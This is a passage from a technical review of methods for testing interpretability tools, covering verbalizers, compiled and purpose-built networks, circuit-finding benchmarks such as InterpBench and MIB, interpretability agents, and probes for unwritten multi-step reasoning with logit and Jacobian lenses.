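Grading errors are another possible cause, and they can push scores in either direction. The five graders agreed almost perfectly on whether an explanation predicted the output (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on intermediate values (0.59) and mistakes (0.52). The researchers also regraded the explanations of wrong outputs after telling the graders, falsely, that the model had answered correctly. Some grades went up, although the explanations hadn't changed. In one problem about Fibonacci numbers, Gemma's output was 2, but the explanation contained a key fact that leads to the right answer, 3. The graders had marked the explanation down because its reasoning didn't lead to 2.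 That is defensible, but it means part of the gap in scores between correct and wrong outputs comes from what the graders were told about the output.

The graders were sometimes too generous to the oracle. Opus can choose whether to reason before grading, and it skipped reasoning far more often for the oracle's fluent answers. One problem asked for the fewest teams that 128 students can form with at most eight students per team, which is 16. The oracle divided 32 people into groups of eight and got 4. All the graders skipped reasoning and gave this answer the top mark for coherence.

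The best evidence that a verbalizer can miss reasoning in the activations comes from a similar test in Bazzani and Mossing (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and had the model answer 4,913 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, without written working. For each problem they sampled five explanations and counted a success if any mentioned a technique that Qwen could plausibly have used, such as "using Vieta's formula". This criterion is lenient enough that an invented explanation could meet it. But they repeated the test during training with the same target model and the same problems, so any change in the score had to come from the autoencoder, apart from noise in the grading.

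The score rose sharply over the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description of the method may not help the reconstructor enough, so further training replaces it with details that help more. If so, training removed useful information from the verbalizer's output.

The Alignment Forum researchers hoped that reducing the reconstruction error alone might fix some of the failures they found, since every public autoencoder reconstructs the soup variants less accurately than a constant guess would. Better reconstruction may well be necessary, but in Bazzani and Mossing's runs, most of the training that improved it also made the explanations less informative about how Qwen solved the problem.

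## Networks whose algorithm is known by construction

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about what Gemma worked out by choosing an algorithm first and then making a network that runs it.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions match what a transformer can do. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Others select positions and average their values, as attention does.

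One program compiled with Tracr calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "xacx", it marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0 to get 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position and outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To compile the program, Tracr works out which variables depend on which and what values each can take. It converts each instruction into an attention or feed-forward block and arranges the blocks in layers so that each variable is computed before it is needed. Finally, it gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and writes out the weights.

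The resulting network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. The marks don't exist until the first feed-forward step has run, so a tool that reports them earlier is wrong. But a verbalizer that recovered "xacx" could work out the marks itself, so a correct report at the right layer could still come from text inversion.

Compiled networks are also much tidier than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network needed only six of its 14 dimensions. A network that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The original network used a separate direction for each position a number could move to, while the compressed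 one apparently stored the position as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

### Swapping one stored value

Researchers use interchange interventions to check whether a network follows a given algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace one of its internal values with the value it computes for a second input, and see whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers.

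Suppose the algorithm is (a + b) + c, and the researchers think that a certain part of the network stores a + b. The first input is 2, 3, 4, so the stored sum is 5 and the output is 9. The second is 6, 1, 9, so the stored sum is 7 and the output is 16. They run the network on the first input but copy in that part's activation from the second. If they are right, the output must be:

(6 + 1) + 4 = 11

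Other results would point to other contents:

| What the part stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing the answer depends on | 9 |
| a | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| b | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| the final answer | 16 |

One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* contrasts this method with probing, which can detect information that the network never uses.

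However, a part that carries a and b separately would also pass this test, because later layers would add the 6, the 1 and the 4 to get 11. Researchers would have to swap smaller pieces to detect the difference. If copying half of the part gives 13, that half holds a on its own.

In a trained network, researchers also don't know which intermediate sum to look for. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trains GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and has to consider three hypotheses about which pair the model adds first.

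### Training a network to follow a circuit

Interchange interventions can also be used for training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) adjusts a network's weights until its internal values behave like the variables of a chosen algorithm. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found that this training is not enough, because it does not restrict the parts of the network that have no role in the algorithm.

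Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and one component computes it. Two spare components add x and −x, which cancel out. The network always gives the right answer, and copying in the main component's value from a run with a different x gives the right answer for that x. But if x is 1 and a researcher copies in the first spare component's value from a run where x is 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. A tool could reasonably include the spare components in the circuit, but this would count as an error because the answer key lists only the main component.

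Gupta and colleagues therefore developed strict interchange intervention training. They start with an ordinary transformer and decide which of its components will play the role of each variable in the algorithm. For each pair of inputs, training then has three steps:

1. Pick a variable and swap its value in both the algorithm and the transformer. Adjust the transformer's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's. In the example with three numbers, the target is 11.
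2. Pick a component with no role in the algorithm and swap its activation. Adjust the weights so that the output stays correct for the first input, which here means 9.
3. Run the transformer without any swap and train it to give the correct answer, again 9.

The second step is new. The 16 main networks were trained until they passed every swap in a separate set of validation inputs. Of the 86 networks in the full collection, 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John.

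The weights of these networks look much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's do, since most of Tracr's weights are zero. Interchange interventions also strongly support the answer key. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time in any of the main networks, and almost never in most of them. Setting activations to zero provides weaker support, because some components outside the circuit then affect the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

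For comparison, they ran swaps on the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, which earlier studies had used as an answer key. Some components outside that circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Swapping the first layer's feed-forward step changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the answer key left it out because the original researchers had not studied it.

Gupta and colleagues used networks with known circuits to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what components it can remove. An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which was better. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, did poorly, but a version that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did about as well as ACDC.

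Plain EAP may have done poorly partly because of how the networks were trained. EAP relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks have very small ones, possibly because they trained them to pass every swap. This weakens their argument that a method which fails on such simple networks will also fail on large ones.

### MIB and ordinary models

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) mostly tests tools on ordinary models, including GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. Its tasks include IOI, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits for these tasks, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by its behaviour.

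The first track is circuit localisation. Each method proposes circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The evaluators keep the circuit's activations and replace all others with those from an altered prompt that has a different answer. Write m for how strongly the model then prefers the original answer to the altered one. The faithfulness of circuit C in model N is:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

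where ∅ is the empty circuit. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 6 for the proposed one, then f = 1.5. The benchmark turns f into two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of f across circuit sizes, so it rewards a circuit for exceeding the full model. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises the same circuit for being 0.5 too high. CPR suits a search for components that help the model to do a task, while CMD suits an attempt to explain what the model actually does.

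*MIB* found that two families of methods worked best: those that estimate each component's importance, such as EAP, and those that learn which components to keep. The benchmark also includes InterpBench, where it can score methods against a known circuit. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these scores for versions of EAP:

| Method | CPR on IOI, GPT-2 (higher is better) | CMD on IOI, GPT-2 (lower is better) | AUROC on InterpBench |
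|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, altered prompts | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The method with the highest CPR is the worst at finding the known circuit. The method in the first row scores by far the worst on GPT-2 but comes second on InterpBench. The comparison is slightly unfair to this method because it estimated the effect of replacing activations with averages, while the evaluators replaced them using altered prompts. Still, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without being close to the true one.

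The shared task invited other researchers to improve on these results, and three teams submitted eight methods. A method that averages the scores of four others had the highest CPR on GPT-2 (2.43) and a CMD of 0.03. These two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because a CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits overshoot the full model by about 1.4 on average. Another team generally did best on CMD by discarding connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to another. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

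Newer results have not settled the matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a method called RelP has the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second-best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two more methods on 12 combinations of model and task. One has a higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot. The other does far better on CMD. Its values of 1 − CMD add up to 9.1 over the 12 combinations, compared with 1.0 for the first method.

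MIB's second track, causal-variable localisation, comes closer to testing what an activation represents. A method has to find where a model stores a particular variable, and the evaluators check that location with interchange interventions. For example, 17 + 25 = 42 involves carrying a one. If the method has correctly located the carry, replacing the activation there with its value from a sum that has no carry should make the model output 32.

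For the carry in Llama's addition, the best of the original methods was distributed alignment search, which uses interventions to learn the relevant directions. It produced the expected output 54% of the time on average and 65% at its best layer. Selecting features from a sparse autoencoder scored 38% and 55%, lower than selecting from the activation's plain dimensions (47% and 58%). *MIB* concludes that sparse autoencoders offer no advantage over plain dimensions. But even the 65% is hard to interpret, because Llama may not carry ones the way people are taught to, in which case no tool could score 100%.

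In the shared task, one team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. On Llama, this raised accuracy for the continent a city is in from 75% to about 84%, but did not help with the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn a variable itself and so seem to find it in a model that doesn't contain it. Hewitt and Liang's more powerful probe had the same problem when it memorised random tags.

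### Agents that explain known circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can explain what the parts of an already identified circuit do. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 InterpBench networks with 163 labelled components. The agent receives the circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It must give each component one of five role tags, describe what the component does, and state what the whole network computes.

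The agent HyVE examines a component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal by intervention. If the test fails, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Two language models grade each written answer, and the lower grade counts.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
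| Network's task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent could probably guess many of the role tags from component type alone. The benchmark has 43 attention components, and exactly 43 components have one of the two tags that describe moving information between positions. The number of components with the other three tags equals the number of feed-forward components. If the first two tags do belong to attention components and the other three to feed-forward components, an agent could choose the most common tag for each type and get 104 of 163 right (64%) without running the network. The descriptions are a better test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

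An agent can also infer the network's task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, using the same Claude model. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the networks and never loaded four of them. Inferring the task from the examples is much like a verbalizer answering from the prompt. HyVE's interventions were of some use, since removing that step lowered its accuracy on the task by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

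The researchers then tried HyVE on a circuit in an ordinary model, the one Mamidanna and colleagues had found for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude described eight of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as important because the logit lens showed the answer there, even when interventions showed that the component had little effect. Ten components are limited evidence, but the results suggest that a model that explains small, purpose-built networks well may not do as well on ordinary models.

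### Recalling a published circuit

Khan and colleagues left the IOI networks out of their benchmark because an agent might have read about that circuit during training. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this risk is real. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those in six published circuit analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a single call to Claude that received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run more experiments.

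The researchers then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any results. It listed the attention heads by layer and number and described what each group does. This knowledge had not been obvious from the agent's ordinary work, in which it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and gave explanations that did not match the paper perfectly. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude showed no sign of recalling the paper but could guess a similar algorithm from the task.

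To find out how much the Claude agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled copies. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled part exceeded 70%, and then it fell sharply, so memory alone can't account for the agent's score. But the experiment doesn't show that an agent that had never read about the circuit would have done as well. Moderate noise may have had little effect because the agent filled gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible.

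The published explanations also contained questionable labels. One paper describes a head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, and an agent that disagreed would have lost marks. But when Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

One proposed score needs no expert labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. The experts' groups scored better than random ones on all five tasks tested, and usually better than the agent's average. But the score checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads together and still describe their job incorrectly.

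### Small networks and single answers

The most obvious objection to purpose-built networks is their size. Each InterpBench network does one simple task, whereas a language model does many at once. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because their networks have too few features for a meaningful result. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) argues that researchers who want exactly known circuits have little choice but to use such networks, because there is no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. It adds more networks to InterpBench, which it argues has too few to train a tool that learns to find circuits.

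A real model may also have no single correct circuit, like the network with two interchangeable units in the dead salmon argument. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. It finds several circuits that reproduce the same network's behaviour perfectly and several interpretations of a single circuit. It also finds several algorithms with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, so an explanation that passes every swap may not be the only one that does.

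Later work found similar ambiguity in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varies the inputs for a fixed task on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search returns circuits with different components, but the circuits are interchangeable, so the differences may not matter much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varies seven choices an analyst must make, and the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and rarer when it is high. It also finds that setting neurons to zero leads to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

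Strict training largely avoids this ambiguity in InterpBench because it stops components outside the circuit from affecting the answer. But it also makes the networks less realistic. Ordinary models often have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the main ones, and strict training penalises these backups. A tool could therefore score perfectly on InterpBench and still give wrong results on a model that has them.

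Researchers who agree on how to find circuits can still disagree about whether two circuits are the same. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They listed the 10 most important attention heads in a normal network and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.666, which is about the overlap between two lists that share eight heads.

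But many heads had equal scores, and the software had broken ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, using the same networks and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. They recommend that researchers who claim two models share a circuit also report their tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

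Some of their conclusions did not depend on such choices. In the sparse network, they disabled the components that were in the circuit for a two-rule proof but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. They intervened on only one network, so they didn't have to decide whether two circuits matched.

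## Multi-step questions whose middle step can be inferred

Researchers can check a tool's findings against the known workings of a purpose-built network, but such networks do very little. As a compromise, they can take an ordinary model, which does far more but whose workings are unknown, and ask it a question that it could hardly answer without first working out one particular thing. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. If a model outputs "radon" immediately, without writing out any steps, it probably represented 86 before answering, and a good tool should find 86 in its activations.

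The 86 is only an inference, though. It assumes that the model reached radon by the route a person would take.

### Getting to the answer without the middle step

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A person would think of John Lennon and then of Yoko Ono. But many texts mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model may have learned to connect them directly. In that case, a benchmark that counts "Lennon" as the correct middle step would reward a tool for describing a step that never happened.

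Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude such questions. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and a model trained on text where her name often appears near "United States" can answer correctly without working out the year. A model could also guess a frequently mentioned country without using her name.

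The researchers generated about 100,000 questions by joining pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database. Most developers don't release their training data, so the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from public collections instead. They discarded any question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document, which left 7,232. For each model, they also dropped questions that it could still get right after they replaced the name with something vague, such as "the person". They then calculated:

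composability = questions answered correctly / questions where the model knows both separate facts

The best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, composed the facts in 84.5% and 82.6% of cases when the intermediate was a country, but in only 5.7% and 6.7% when it was a year. The country result comes from at most 166 questions, nearly all of which ask for a national anthem or a numeric country code, while the year result comes from a pool of almost 7,000.

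GPT-4o combined 92.8% of all the facts it knew when it could write out its reasoning, but it rarely did so without writing it out. Yang and colleagues also built a similar dataset without their safeguards, and measured composability was about three times as high. Anyone testing a tool on unfiltered questions would therefore often be looking for a middle step that the model had skipped.

The search of public documents can't rule out that the starting point and the answer appeared together in a model's training data. Yang and colleagues could check every training sequence for OLMo 7B, because its training data are public. They found 13 questions that OLMo answered correctly at some stage of training even though the starting point and the answer had never appeared in the same sequence. For 12 of them, it had first learned the two separate facts. The sample is tiny, but memorised association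 is a poor explanation for these results.

Invented facts rule out memorisation more thoroughly, but they cause the opposite error. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts, but without writing out their reasoning they did no better than chance on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. They often succeeded when only one of the facts was invented, such as when they learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python and were asked who created Kevin's favourite language.

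*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces a similar failure to the intermediate result. The researchers fine-tuned models to change a fact, such as someone's country of citizenship. The models could state the new country, but when a question required a second step, that step often still used the old one. The researchers then replaced the activation at the words describing the country with one that the original model produced for the new country in a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on 213 questions from 21–28% to about 55%, while inserting an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The second step therefore seems to depend on an intermediate result stored at that position, at least in these models.

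### Newer models and longer chains

The intermediate answers in Greenblatt's questions are mostly numbers, so the questions are more like the year questions in SOCRATES than the country ones. One three-step question is to name the state flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also tried to combine facts that are unlikely to appear together.

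| Model | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. It adds no information but gives the model more token positions at which to compute. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround to block it and marked any response containing reasoning as wrong. Undetected reasoning could have inflated the scores, but this is unlikely. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

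*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. With reasoning turned off, these models correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more steps, although they could recall each fact separately. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. The paper's filter is weaker than the one in SOCRATES. It removes a chain if Wikidata links entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but it does not search ordinary text for such links. One of the paper's example questions is what year the director of *Jaws* was born, and an article about the film could easily mention both Steven Spielberg and his birth year.

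The best closed models of late 2026 probably do better than Gemini 3 Pro, given the progress in unwritten reasoning that Lindsey reports for Claude Mythos 5.2. Small models can still fail at two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It told them the birth years of three people, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the other three. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. Many public verbalizers read models of about this size, though those models had more training. If such a verbalizer fails to report an intermediate step, the model may not have computed one.

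A model may also produce the expected intermediates in an unexpected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which the result of each step of a question became readable. When Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question. The first intermediate became readable only at layer 5.6, at the token where the question names its subject. This reversal did not occur with two-step questions.

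Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once and later layers select among them. Memorised associations could also explain some of the early answers, because the researchers did not filter out questions whose start and answer appear together in text. Patchscopes may also have supplied some of the answers itself. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that assumes the steps occur in logical order could give a tool a lower score for an accurate reading.

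### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used questions like these to test the Jacobian lens, which they present as a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer, which works only if both layers use the same directions for the same concepts. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation into the directions the last layer uses.

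To build the translation for layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation at position t would alter the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. These rates of change form a matrix, called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

The reading for an activation h is then:

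lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W turns a final-layer activation into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and in the final layer (1, 0) stands for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider". If a middle layer uses (1, 0) for "spider", the logit lens outputs "web". But if increasing the first number in the middle layer tends to increase the second number in the final layer, J(ℓ) turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens outputs "spider".

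The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last few layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens often produces meaningful words where the logit lens does not, although Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens quite useful. They had less success with the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer and so tends to give the answer instead of the intermediate. The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens may depend on the model and task. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that, on DeepSeek V3, these two lenses located intermediates at the same layers and positions, with accuracies within two percentage points of each other.

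One of Anthropic's test prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranks 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, then 42 a little later, and the answer, 49, near the end.

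The arithmetic reading is more convincing than the spider reading. The lens is a fixed matrix for each layer, so it can't recover the sum from the activations and then multiply it. If 42 appears, the target model very probably computed it. But a matrix can contain simple associations. Texts that mention webs often go on to mention spiders, so "spider" could appear in a reading partly because the activation represents webs.

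### Swapping the spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked their readings by causal intervention. Each token has a direction in the lens, v. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each direction the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything else alone. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the two directions, V⁺ its pseudoinverse (the matrix that extracts the two amounts), and c = V⁺h. Then:

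h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

For example, if "spider" is the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (3, 0.5, 2), the swap produces (0.5, 3, 2). When the researchers made this swap at every position in the question about legs, Claude's output changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, swapping the intermediate for another of the same kind produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

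The "ant" direction may already contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer and the model would not need to take the second step. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model uses the intermediate to compute the answer. This is good evidence against the objection for the set of prompts as a whole, but it doesn't rule it out for every prompt.

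A concept can appear in the lens without playing any part in the task at hand. In one of the paper's experiments, Claude received passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whether Claude had to name it, answer a question that depended on it, or continue the text. But swapping "Spanish" for "French" affected only the first two tasks. After the swap, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The paper's experiments suggest a more limited description of the lens than the one in Anthropic's announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which calls it "a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying".

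The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places. This requires some record of their length, but no number appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked Claude for the line length.

Swapping number words also worked poorly in a separate experiment, which tested whether the same swap works in different questions. Claude may handle small numbers in some other way, or its representations of them may not line up with the directions for single number tokens. The middle step in the Tesla question is a number, 86, so failing to find it with the lens would be weak evidence that the model had skipped it.

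The lens outputs a ranked list of tokens, which limits it in other ways. Barez and colleagues point out that many concepts take more than one token to name, and that readings from early layers are noisy. In Sonnet 4.5, the useful range runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that they can't make sense of some readings.

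### Models that reason in hidden states

Some experimental models take several steps before answering but never write them down. They feed the final layer's activation back in as the next input instead of converting it into a word. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. Every model had six hidden steps.

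Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the hidden steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models gave almost the same answers without those steps, so any reasoning a tool found in them would have been irrelevant to the answer. The researchers therefore restricted the rest of the study to arithmetic word problems, where the steps did matter.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 minutes per sudoku, and she completes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected working is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers applied the model's last step to each hidden state, as the logit lens does, and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. A search program started from 70, looked for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then looked for the numbers that produce each.

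The program found a complete solution in 65–93% of the problems that the models solved, depending on the model, and in 24–36% of those they got wrong. As a control, the researchers searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one of the five in only 2–8% of cases.

The high figures depend on letting the program take numbers from the question. Without that, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, which mostly encoded the results of steps and not the numbers that went into them. Taking numbers from the question also makes the search too easy on short problems. If the model correctly answers a one-step problem, the answer is present by definition and the other numbers are in the question, so the search can't fail. The control is rather lenient too, because another problem's solution usually involves unrelated numbers.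 A stricter control would use wrong steps made from the same numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't require the solution in advance. It takes the highest-ranked number at each hidden step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In Carmen's problem, 40 could come from 5 × 8 or 30 + 10. Changing the number of sudokus from 8 to 9 and running the model again can distinguish the two. The result should become 45 if the model was computing 5 × 8, and stay at 40 if it was computing 30 + 10. The researchers ran three such tests for each candidate step, then joined the steps that passed into a full solution.

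For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, this produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three tests, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. For Coconut on Llama, it was up to 49 points lower than for the GPT-2 version. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that even these results may be optimistic, because both designs learn from written solutions. A model that developed its hidden reasoning without such examples might be much harder to interpret.

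Changing the question is a useful check because it can rule out a plausible calculation that the model did not perform. It changes the text along with the activations, but that isn't a problem here because a matrix that converts activations into tokens can't multiply 5 by 9. A verbalizer, however, could pass the check by recovering the new question and doing the multiplication itself, which would also change its output from 40 to 45.

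### When the tool can work out 86 itself

A verbalizer that recovers "Tesla", "died" and "atomic number" from the activations can output 86 because it has learned how old Tesla was when he died. It would do so whether the target model had computed 86, associated Tesla with radon directly, or guessed. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains small adapters that let a model describe its own activations, and tests whether they detect the middle step in two-step questions such as "The capital of the country of origin of Tom Clancy's Rainbow Six Siege is". The adapters could likewise name the country without detecting it, because a model that can get from the game to its country while answering can probably do the same while describing its activations.

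How much evidence a correct intermediate provides depends on how often each kind of tool would produce it:

odds after = odds before × P("86" if the tool reads it) / P("86" if the tool works it out)

Suppose a tool that reads the intermediate step would output 86 in 90% of trials, and a tool that recovers the question and answers it would output 86 in 85%. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a correct output raises the probability that the tool read the intermediate step from 50% to only 51%. More questions of the same kind would help little, since a small difference in scores could mean that one tool is better at recalling facts.

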